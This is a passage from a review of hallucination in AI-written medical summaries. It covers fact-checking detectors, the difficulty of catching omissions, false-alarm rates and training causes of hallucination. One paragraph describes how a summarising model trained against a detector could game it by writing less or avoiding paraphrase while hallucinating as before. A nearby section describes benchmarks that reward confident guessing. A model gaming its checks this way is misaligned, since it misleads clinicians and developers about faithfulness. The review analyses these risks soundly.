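4. The judge compares the claim with those facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

According to one model-written summary, a man with infected bile ducts was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported. A concept-matching detector would have missed this error if both the intubation and the shock appeared in the record.

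Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, each with one human-written and one model-written summary. They took the majority vote of three clinicians as the correct label. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact matched this label for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences.

The team later expanded the study for *NEJM AI*. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, covering 13,070 statements and nine judge models. Fox and colleagues report in their scribe audit that the best configuration agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements in model-written summaries.

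The 2025 version compares VeriFact's 92.7% with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians, and suggests that the system is better at this than the average clinician. The comparison is unfair for two reasons. The 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% is for single claims. Also, the clinicians were compared with each other, whereas VeriFact was compared with their majority vote, which contains fewer mistakes than any one clinician's labels. Suppose that two clinicians each choose the right label 94% of the time and err independently. With two possible labels, they would agree with each other on only

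0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89

of the claims. So an agreement of 88.5% between clinicians is what one would expect if each of them were right about 94% of the time, and VeriFact's 88.8% on single claims was probably worse than that. The same calculation for whole sentences, where clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time, puts VeriFact about level with them.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that the system catches false statements. Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so a program that labeled every statement "Supported" would have scored well too.

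The three clinicians rarely all agreed that a statement was unsupported. Among statements that at least one of them had labelled Not Supported, agreement between pairs of clinicians was 31% to 34%. These figures are low partly because when two clinicians agree and the third doesn't, only one of the three pairs counts as agreeing. But all three gave different labels to 478 statements, and together these figures imply that fewer than one in ten of the statements that any clinician labelled Not Supported got that label from all three. The clinicians' labels, which serve as the correct answers, are therefore least reliable for the statements a detector is meant to find.

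Each step can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The splitting step turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense. The search step can miss the one note that supports a true claim, so the claim looks unsupported. In one configuration, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.66 when the judge received five facts to 0.88 when it received 50, the most the team's hardware allowed.

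The system also treats the record as complete and true. When Chung and colleagues ran it on the human-written summaries, agreement was only about 79%, even after they merged the two negative labels. The doctors who wrote those summaries knew things from the bedside and other wards that were missing from the available notes. A clinician who improves a model's draft by adding such knowledge would probably trigger more flags.

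### LLM judges and CuraView

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to give it the whole source and the whole summary and ask for a rating. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, Croxford and colleagues had a judge rate summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its ratings agreed well with clinicians' (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and each took 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes. Such ratings are useful for comparing two summarising tools, but they don't identify which sentence is false.

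A judge that labels individual claims can detect unsupported statements, although its labels depend heavily on the prompt, as they did in the scribe audit. In their study of inserted diagnoses, Liu and colleagues told the judge not to use outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the reference never mentions counts as "not addressed". Their prompt also treats certainty as part of the claim, so a summary that states a diagnosis outright contradicts a reference that only raises it as a possibility. With a more permissive prompt, the judge could accept both claims.

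CuraView, a May 2026 system by Ye and colleagues, checks discharge summaries for unsupported statements. It converts a patient's record into a knowledge graph, a network that links items such as diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. For each sentence of the summary, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model grades the evidence on a four-step scale from strong support to contradiction. The graph can connect a drug in one table of the record to a diagnosis in another, a link that a search for similar text may miss. It has to be built carefully, since prompts adapted to medicine cut it from 240 items per patient to 58 and raised the detection score by 43%.

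The test covered 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients. The detector, a fine-tuned model with 14 billion weights, caught 90.9% of the contradictions (its recall, or sensitivity), and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct (its precision). Recall and precision combine into a score of 0.83, compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for detectors modelled on two earlier methods. One of those methods, QAGS, generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers.

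One part of CuraView deliberately created the errors used to train and test its detector, for instance by changing a blood glucose of 96 to 196. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise patterns specific to those generated errors. Real errors, such as one involving a thumb splint that was proposed and then rejected, may be harder to find.

### Why omissions are harder to see than inventions

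All of the detectors above take something in the summary and look for it in the source, so they have nothing to look for when the summary omits a fact. Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters for LLM judges. They corrected consultation notes against the transcripts, then made 500 flawed copies, removing one fact from 298 and adding or altering something in the other 202. They then ran eight versions of a judge on the flawed and the corrected notes.

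The main measure is how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would average 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge has no clean copy for comparison. On single notes, the best version that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

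Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge needs something to check. If a note contains an invented aspirin allergy, the judge can compare those words with the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the judge has no words to compare and must work out whether anything is missing. An earlier study outside medicine, AbsenceBench, found the same weakness and attributed it to attention, the mechanism by which language models relate pieces of text to each other, because a gap contains no text to relate. Placing visible markers where text had been removed restored much of the lost performance, but this requires already knowing where the gaps are.

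Asking the judge to look for omissions, averaging eight answers, and having software optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Most of these changes made the judge flag more or fewer notes overall, whether or not the notes contained errors. Reversing the direction of the check helped. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, then decides separately for each one whether the note contains it. On a held-out set of notes, this raised the score on omissions from 0.57 for a plain judge to 0.79. A judge that received such a list but gave one overall score reached only 0.63, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts on each fact.

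Ayadi and colleagues reversed their entailment test in the same way, with the summary as the premise and each field of the record as a hypothesis.

The two improved methods still miss most omissions. The first flags a note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. The second puts the whole procedure into a single prompt and lets the model reason. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. When the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note, the second method caught only 4 of 57 omissions and the first caught none. Neither method's threshold transferred to real scribe notes.

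LLM judges in general can detect omissions better than "close to chance" suggests. The main tests used one GPT-family model with reasoning turned off, and turning it on raised a plain judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with an ordinary prompt caught about 20% of the omissions, with no more than 3.6% false alarms. But both models were still much better at finding added or altered content. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether or not they were omissions.

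The reversed check, which works from a list of facts, scored only 0.66 at detecting added or altered content, well below an ordinary judge. To cover both kinds of error, a hospital would need to check the summary against the source and the source against the summary.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in about 1.5% of sentences. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of those sentences (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). In 10,000 sentences, it would produce these results:

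| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Sound sentences | 985 | 8,865 | 9,850 |
| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

The detector correctly classifies 90% of hallucinated sentences and 90% of sound ones, but only 135 of its 1,120 flags, or 12%, are correct because there are 66 times as many sound sentences as hallucinated ones. If 10% of sentences were hallucinated, half of the flags would be correct. When only 1.5% are hallucinated, the detector would need to classify about 98.6% of sound sentences correctly for half of its flags to be correct.

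A paper's reported precision therefore applies only to the mix of sentences in its test. CuraView's precision of 76.5% comes from a test with planted errors. If contradictions made up 10% of the sentences in that test, the same detector would have a precision of about 31% on summaries where they make up 1.5%. If they made up 30% of the test sentences, its precision on those summaries would be about 10%.

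The detector in the table flags 11.2% of sentences, more than seven times the true hallucination rate, so a study that reported its flags as hallucinations would greatly overstate how often they occur.

Such a detector can still help a reviewer, who could find 90% of the hallucinations by reading only the 11% of sentences it flags. Running a second, equally accurate detector on the flagged sentences would raise the share of correct flags to about 55% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two language models that read the same ambiguous passage may well make the same mistake.

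The false alarms do more harm when software acts on the flags automatically. A filter that deleted every flagged sentence would remove the 135 hallucinated sentences and 985 sound ones, or about seven sound sentences for each hallucinated one. Some of the sound sentences would contain an allergy or a follow-up plan, and deleting them would create omissions, which the detector cannot identify.

A less drastic filter rewrites the flagged text. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one for medical questions, in which a model rewrites each fact that the checker judges false and then checks it again, for up to three rounds. When the error rate is low, most of the facts sent for rewriting would already be correct, and each rewrite could introduce a mistake.

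Researchers also use detectors to train summarising models, by rewarding them for summaries with fewer flags. Random false alarms would do limited damage to this training. The detector in the example above is nine times as likely to flag a hallucinated sentence as a sound one, so over many summaries the model would still be rewarded for faithfulness.

False alarms often follow a pattern, like the flags for "pregnancy" in Ayadi and colleagues' study. A model trained against that detector could reduce its flag count by no longer explaining ovulation. If the detector were a strict judge, the model could avoid paraphrase and reasonable inference, and with almost any detector it could simply write less. In each case, the flag count would fall even if the model hallucinated as often as before in the remaining sentences. To find out whether training has made the summaries more faithful, researchers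 need a check that was not used in training, preferably by people, and a separate count of omissions.

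## Why do models write things the record does not support?

Researchers have proposed many causes of hallucination. Kim and colleagues, for example, list noisy training data, overconfidence, unfamiliar cases and weak medical reasoning. Six explanations matter most for summaries, and the evidence for them is uneven. Several teams have tested whether models learn from flawed training summaries to add unsupported facts, by changing the summaries and checking the effect on the output. The other explanations depend mostly on argument, or on experiments that changed several things at once.

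### Training summaries that contain extra facts

Developers fine-tune summarising models on pairs of sources and human-written summaries. Hospital databases contain many such pairs, but the doctors who wrote the summaries had also talked to patients and colleagues, so the summaries often contain facts missing from the source. If a summary gives a follow-up appointment date that isn't in the source, the model learns to write a date even when the source doesn't provide one.

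Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues tested this explanation in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), using records from a Boston hospital. Their source was the hospital course, and the summary was the plain-language discharge instructions for the patient. Two senior medical students checked 100 doctor-written summaries against their sources and found 286 unsupported statements. According to *Reverse Probing* (2026), these made up 7.33% of the text by length, compared with 2.05% in 100 summaries written by models. Most of the doctors' extra facts were probably true, since the source was only one section of the record.

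The team then removed or replaced the unsupported statements by hand. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 (70 billion weights) on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also put five original or five cleaned summaries in GPT-4's prompt as examples. The students checked 20 new summaries from each version, in shuffled order so they could not tell which version wrote each one.

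| Model | Examples it received | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the training data cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% without causing more omissions. But the test used only 20 summaries, and the counts varied a lot between summaries. In an unpaired comparison, the difference of 1.05 hallucinations per summary is only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. A paired comparison might give a firmer result, because both sets of summaries covered the same patients. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so a developer using a strong model could leave flawed examples out of the prompt.

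After training on the cleaned data, Llama 2 still produced an average of 1.55 hallucinations per summary, so flawed training summaries can't be the only cause. In one published example, both versions of the model generated an incorrect instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

Adams, Shing and colleagues had found the same problem on a larger scale in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022). They used doctors' accounts of whole hospital stays as reference summaries and all the earlier notes as the source. In an automatic test, 59% of about a million reference sentences lacked full support in the notes. According to one sentence, a patient had received cough medicine with codeine, but the matching notes mentioned only an occasional cough. The 59% figure is probably too high, because about 15% of the failing sentences contained no unsupported medical term and failed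 only because their wording differed too much from the notes.

The team trained a second model to rewrite the unsupported sentences to match the notes. They then trained summarising models on three versions of the data. With the original references, 36.8% of the medical terms in the model's summaries were absent from the source. Dropping the worst-supported references lowered this to 18.4%, and rewriting them lowered it to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on the method. Rewriting also kept every training example, and the resulting models covered more of the supported content.

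These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the team chose among possible rewrites with an automatic score that they also used in the evaluation. For the human check, one clinician rated only ten cases. The average rating for consistency with the source rose from 1.5 out of 5 with the original references to 3.5 with the rewritten ones, but coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7.

The same problem arises if scribe companies train models on clinicians' corrections. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (*Actionable Feedback*, 2026) studied 30,000 notes from a commercial scribe and estimate that in more than 45% of them, clinicians made at least one change that the model's input did not support. Most of the team worked at Abridge, which has access to such data but can't publish it. So for their experiment, they had GPT-5.5 simulate the edits by revising model-written drafts to match doctors' own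 summaries of 5,821 hospital stays.

The team fine-tuned three small models on the edited drafts. The models' summaries then shared more medical terms with the doctors' summaries but agreed less with the source on all three measures. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Reversing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of this damage, and faithfulness rose steadily as the team removed a larger share of them. This is the best evidence that the unsupported edits themselves cause the harm, because a general side effect of fine-tuning would not depend on how many of them remained.

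Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays and reached similar conclusions. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary more faithful than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on supported edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

The remedy is to clean the training summaries or add the missing documents to the source, and no calibration method does either. Confidence calibration could even fail to detect the problem, because a model may correctly predict that a doctor would write "follow up with your primary care doctor" when nothing in the source mentions it. Calibration tuning is more promising because developers can rank summaries by their agreement with the source instead of their similarity to a reference. Adams adopted this method in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries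 from the Electronic Health Record*, partly to rely less on references.

### Learning from one correct answer

Ordinary fine-tuning also gives the model no examples of bad summaries. It adjusts the weights to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the source and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the reference summary. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each reference word, given the source and the reference words before it.

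Suppose the reference summary says "no evidence of pneumonia" and the model gives the first word, "no", a probability of 70%. The loss for that word is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, whether the other 30% goes to "without", which could begin a harmless paraphrase, or to "evidence", which could begin a reversal of the finding. Training makes both alternatives less likely, but it does not penalize "evidence" more heavily, even though reversing the finding is much worse than paraphrasing it.

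A second mismatch is known as exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the earlier words of a human-written reference, but when it writes its own summary, it predicts from the words it has already written. Training therefore gives it no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it invents a diagnosis in one sentence, it may add a matching treatment in the next.

This explanation describes the training method accurately, but it's harder to show how many hallucinations the method causes. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer corrected versions of its own summaries, which cut hallucinations from 29 to 15. Ordinary fine-tuning on doctors' summaries raised them to 57. The result fits the explanation, but the doctors' summaries came from the same hospital's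 records as those in Hegselmann and colleagues' study, so unsupported facts in the doctors' summaries could explain the increase. Separating the two causes would require testing both kinds of training on summaries equally free of unsupported facts.

Calibration tuning addresses this problem directly by showing the model better and worse summaries of the same source and training it to assign the better ones a higher probability.

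### Rewards for guessing

The best-known general theory of hallucination is that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make two separate arguments for this theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first argument concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is correct. They prove that the two error rates are linked:

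err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. On the right, err_judge is how often the model would misclassify statements if its own probabilities decided which ones were valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements it could make, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration.

Birthdays illustrate the formula. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and no pattern in the training text lets a model work out a date it has not seen. Errors are then unavoidable unless δ is large. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match its training text. For facts like birthdays, good calibration in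 this sense therefore makes some hallucination inevitable.

The second argument concerns the tests developers use to compare and improve finished models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong scoring. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. Answering with confidence *p* then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%.

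The first argument applies only weakly to summaries, because a model that can't infer a patient's date of birth can still copy it from the record. The theorem formally covers models that receive a prompt, including one that contains the source. But it predicts many errors only where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, and having the source should make them much easier to distinguish.

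Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that contradict the prompt. Several models gave wrong answers when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", though one that reasoned step by step counted correctly. They treat the miscounting as a weakness of the particular models, and a scribe that halves a clearly stated dose of paracetamol seems to make the same sort of mistake.

The second argument applies to some summaries. If a source lacks a fact, the model can usually leave the topic out, which it can't do with an exam question. Guessing is rewarded when a form has a space to fill, or when developers score summaries by their overlap with a reference. Most discharge instructions mention a follow-up visit, for instance, so a model that always mentions one will tend to earn a higher ROUGE score, whether or not the source mentions one. Hegselmann and colleagues' results are consistent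 with this. An older model, trained on tens of thousands of doctor-written summaries, had the best ROUGE scores, but raters found GPT-4's summaries better on all five qualities they judged, including consistency with the source.

The incentive to guess could also affect tools that search a long record before writing. Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring without a penalty for errors still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

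Training may also discourage hedging. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate models' answers often prefer confident, fluent text, and models trained on their ratings learn to produce it. In a medical summary, this could turn "possible peptic ulcer" into "peptic ulcer disease". But when Liu and colleagues inserted a tentative diagnosis into hospital notes, the summarising model nearly always kept the hedge, so the effect may be small in this setting.

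Kalai and colleagues support their theory with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train a model under their proposed scoring and count its hallucinations, in medicine or elsewhere. The remedy would be to penalise an unsupported statement more heavily than an omission. They call the intended result "behavioral calibration", in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. Confidence calibration fits this cause best of the six.

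### Missing information

A note template can reward guessing when it has a field that the record cannot fill. If a patient phones the clinic, the Objective field should read "not examined" or be left blank, but two of the three scribes in Fox and colleagues' audit wrote up examinations for telephone calls. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-4 similarly filled in the blanks in emergency notes.

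Sometimes the information exists but nobody gives it to the model. Fox and colleagues' scribes received no patient record, which may explain many of the identities and dates they invented, but the team did not test this by rerunning the scribes with a record. A record might prevent most of those errors, but it could also introduce others, such as listing a medicine the patient no longer takes.

Models can be very accurate when they receive all the information they need. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) covers 135 model-written letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The prompts supplied all the clinical details, and the evaluators found no invented drugs, test values or trials. They warn that a model with an incomplete record might fill the gaps from its general knowledge, but they did not test this.

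The closest thing to a test comes from radiology. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, studied models that write reports from chest X-rays. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one and write phrases such as "new from prior exam". Models trained on these reports without the earlier scans learned to invent comparisons. The team retrained three models with more of the information a radiologist would have, including earlier scans, the reason for the examination and additional chest views. They report that invented comparisons fell by 12.2% in the findings section and 18.0% in the impression.

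Because the team added several kinds of information at once, the effect of the earlier scans alone is unclear. The models also worked from images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text summaries. Still, the experiment shows that developers can give the model the material the radiologist had used, instead of deleting unsupported sentences from the training data.

Using a separate query for each section of a note may also help. The system in *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026), which does this for SOAP notes written from audio, produced fewer unsupported claims and numbers than a fine-tuned baseline. The study compared whole systems, so the separate queries may not explain all of the improvement.

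The practical remedies are to connect the model to the record and to let it leave a section empty. Calibration can't supply a missing fact. A calibrated threshold could flag a doubtful entry for review, but it would need a good measure of how well the record supports the entry. The model's own probability may be a poor measure, because a phrase like "Heart sounds normal" is so common in medical notes that the model may give it a high probability even if nobody listened to the patient's heart.

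### Long records, conflicting notes and poor audio

Summarising a hospital stay requires far more selection than summarising a short visit. In Adams, Shing and colleagues' data, the average stay had 29 notes and 703 sentences, and the doctor's summary was about one-twentieth as long. A model has to find the relevant sentences, combine them and keep each fact with the right date and problem.

Sentences may also become less faithful to the record as a summary gets longer. The Adams thesis reports that an automatic score of faithfulness per sentence was lower in longer summaries. Experts who annotated errors in hospital-course summaries also found a higher error rate in longer ones. Exposure bias could explain this, since an early mistake can affect more text in a longer summary. But patients with long summaries also tend to have more complicated illnesses, so length may not be the cause.

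Jeong and colleagues found that longer summaries are not necessarily less faithful. After training on supported edits, one of their models wrote summaries that averaged 220 words instead of 109, with little or no loss of faithfulness.

Conflicting notes cause a different problem. Suppose an admission note lists warfarin, a blood thinner, and a later note records that a doctor stopped it. A summary that lists warfarin as a current medicine would be wrong, even though the admission note supports it. If staff copied the admission note forward every day for a week, seven more notes would support the same error. A model can therefore be wrong even when it copies its wording from the notes, and the thesis found many errors in summaries that consisted largely of copied text. To measure how much conflicting notes contribute, researchers would need to add them to otherwise identical records and count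 the resulting hallucinations.

One remedy is to make the model plan each sentence. In another experiment from the thesis, software selected the important diagnoses, treatments and other medical terms from the notes, and the model had to list the ones it would use before writing each sentence. This improved faithfulness and coverage in two fine-tuned models that had often invented medical terms.

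Scribes can also make errors before they summarise. *JYVA at BeTraC* reports nine dialogues with degraded speech in its data and two with more than two minutes of continuous non-verbal sound. In their audit, Fox and colleagues played audio to two scribes but gave the third a transcript, so only the first two could have misheard a word. When a note lists cetirizine instead of Cetraben, the speech recogniser may have misheard the name, or the language model may have replaced it with a more familiar one.

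If the speech recogniser writes the wrong drug and the model repeats it, comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the error, because the two match. Someone has to check the note against the recording. Confidence calibration could help at this stage because a recogniser can mark its lowest-confidence words, but only if the software passes those marks on to the summarising model or the clinician.

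### The wording of the instruction

Small changes to a prompt can change what a model writes. The largest reported effect is in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned the same model twice on 28,673 hospital records to write discharge instructions for patients. One version always received a 21-word prompt, and the other a 587-word prompt that described the structure, tone and safety information to include. Two physicians reviewed 40 pairs of outputs and rated 34 of the short-prompt outputs unsafe, compared with two of the long-prompt ones.

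The difference is too large to attribute to wording alone. The team also tested five models that they had not fine-tuned, and switching from a short prompt to a long one changed those models' scores only modestly. With the short prompt, all five had higher ROUGE-L scores than the fine-tuned model. Training on thousands of examples should have made that model better at matching doctors' instructions, so something probably went wrong in training.

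The physicians' ratings also measured safety in general, including whether the instructions contained the necessary warnings. The team gave selected examples of hallucinations but did not count them. In one, a patient came in with vertigo, but the short-prompt model described worsening language problems and heart disease. The long-prompt model described the dizziness correctly but added Valium, which the doctor's instructions did not mention.

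Two studies described earlier provide better evidence on hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues found that hallucination counts varied widely between prompts and procedures. In Ayadi and colleagues' study, fewer facts failed an automatic check when the prompt told the models to stay close to the evidence. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect faithfulness, although neither study explains why a particular phrase helps.

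The obvious remedy is to test several prompts on real records and keep the one that produces the fewest hallucinations and omissions. Soft-prompt calibration instead aims to make summaries vary less when a user rewords the instruction. This would make a tool more predictable, but the model could still repeat the same invented diagnosis under every wording.

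## What does calibration mean, and can a model's confidence reveal its errors?

Researchers who work on medical summaries use the word "calibration" for four different things.

| Name | What developers adjust | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | The probability given to each statement | Statements given 80% have support in the source about 80% of the time |
| Soft-prompt calibration | Learned vectors that the model receives with its prompt | Summaries vary less when a user rewords the instruction |
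| Calibration tuning | The model's weights | The model assigns higher probability to better summaries than to worse ones |
| Conformal risk control | The threshold at which software flags a sentence | An average error rate on new cases stays below a chosen limit |

Only confidence calibration uses the word "calibration" in its standard statistical sense. The best-known soft-prompt method is SPeC (Soft Prompt-Based Calibration), from 2023. As a recent example of conformal risk control, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags doubtful sentences.

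None of the results in the right-hand column is a reduction in hallucinations. Confidence calibration, for instance, changes a sentence's confidence score but not the sentence itself. It could still help, because software could send low-confidence sentences to a clinician to check. But this only works if the model's confidence tends to be lower for unsupported sentences than for supported ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this.

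### Calibration error and the power to discriminate

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023) take this usual illustration from the statistician Dawid in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Similarly, a model that writes summaries is calibrated if the source supports about 30% of the sentences to which the model assigns a 30% chance of being supported.

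The commonest measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the statements into groups with similar confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of statements that turned out correct, and then average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share correct in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

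Here *n*_b is the number of statements in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences. It gives 80 of them a confidence of 0.95, and the source supports 72 of those, or 90%. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.60, and the source supports 8, or 40%. Then

ECE = 0.80 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.20 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

The model is overconfident in both groups, but its scores are still useful. A clinician with time to check only 20 sentences could read the low-confidence group and find 12 of the 20 unsupported sentences.

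Now suppose the software gives all 100 sentences a confidence of 0.80. The source supports 80 of them, so the ECE is a perfect 0. But the scores no longer separate supported sentences from unsupported ones, so the clinician would have to choose 20 sentences at random and would find four unsupported ones on average. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

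Researchers therefore measure discrimination separately, usually with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct statement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the example there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The supported sentence has the higher score in 72 × 12 = 864 of them, and the two tie in another 672, so

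AUROC = (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75

When every sentence gets a confidence of 0.80, all the pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The scores with worse calibration are more useful for finding errors.

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Jais, an Arabic language model, on 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Jais answered 31% correctly with an average confidence of 62%. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. The ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Mariya computed the AUROC from the top answer's lead over the runner-up. It was only 0.58, and scaling could not raise it because dividing every lead by the same number leaves them in the same order.

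A model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well while being poorly calibrated. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared ten open models on 1,810 medical questions. With one method of measuring confidence, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, yet its calibration was among the worst. For deciding which sentences a clinician should check, poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor separation, because a developer can often correct the confidence scores afterwards.

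### Where a confidence score comes from

The source of confidence estimates that requires the least extra computation is the probability the model already calculates for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Researchers may use the probability of the chosen token or the entropy across all possible tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it assigns all of it to one.

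The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared this approach with using token probabilities. They gave nine models about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The typical rating was at least 90 for every model. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability each model assigned to its answer's letter did better, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87. When GPT-4o's probability was above the best threshold, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it.

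Other medical tests of stated confidence are no more encouraging. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) found that models often reported similar confidence for right and wrong answers. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and almost three-quarters of those contained a hallucination. Newer models varied widely, with an ECE of 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash. These studies covered exam-style questions and images, and did not measure a model's confidence that a record supported a sentence in its summary.

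The good result for token probabilities may not carry over to summaries either. In a multiple-choice exam the whole answer is one letter, so the letter's probability is the model's probability for that answer. A summary can state a fact in many ways. If a model splits its probability between "no fever" and "afebrile", its token probabilities will be low although both versions are correct. Kalai and Vempala add that early language models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated word by word but wrote mostly gibberish. Token probabilities are also sometimes unavailable. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose developers did not give users access to them at the time.

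A method that needs no such access is to run the model several times and check whether its outputs agree. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, had a model write a report from a chest X-ray and then write more reports from the same image. For each sentence in the original report, software extracted the medical terms and computed the share missing from each of the other reports. The sentence's uncertainty was the average of these shares. If a sentence names two findings, and every other report contains the first but none contains the second, its uncertainty is 0.5.

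The most uncertain sentence in a report was the least accurate 82.9% of the time. Discarding the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the factuality scores of the rest by 10%. But the uncertainty and accuracy scores relied on the same term-extraction software, so an extraction mistake could affect both. The models also worked from images rather than hospital notes, where a model that misreads an ambiguous line may misread it the same way every time.

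Consistent output is not proof of quality. Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, had 12 models write ten visit notes from each of 112 role-played consultations, with settings that made the output as repeatable as possible. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, typically wrote exactly the same note all ten times, but its notes were the least similar to the experts' notes. The most similar notes came from GPT-4o mini, which typically never wrote the same note twice. The study measured similarity with BERTScore, which does not measure faithfulness, so the results can't show which model hallucinated more.

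### Entropy of meanings

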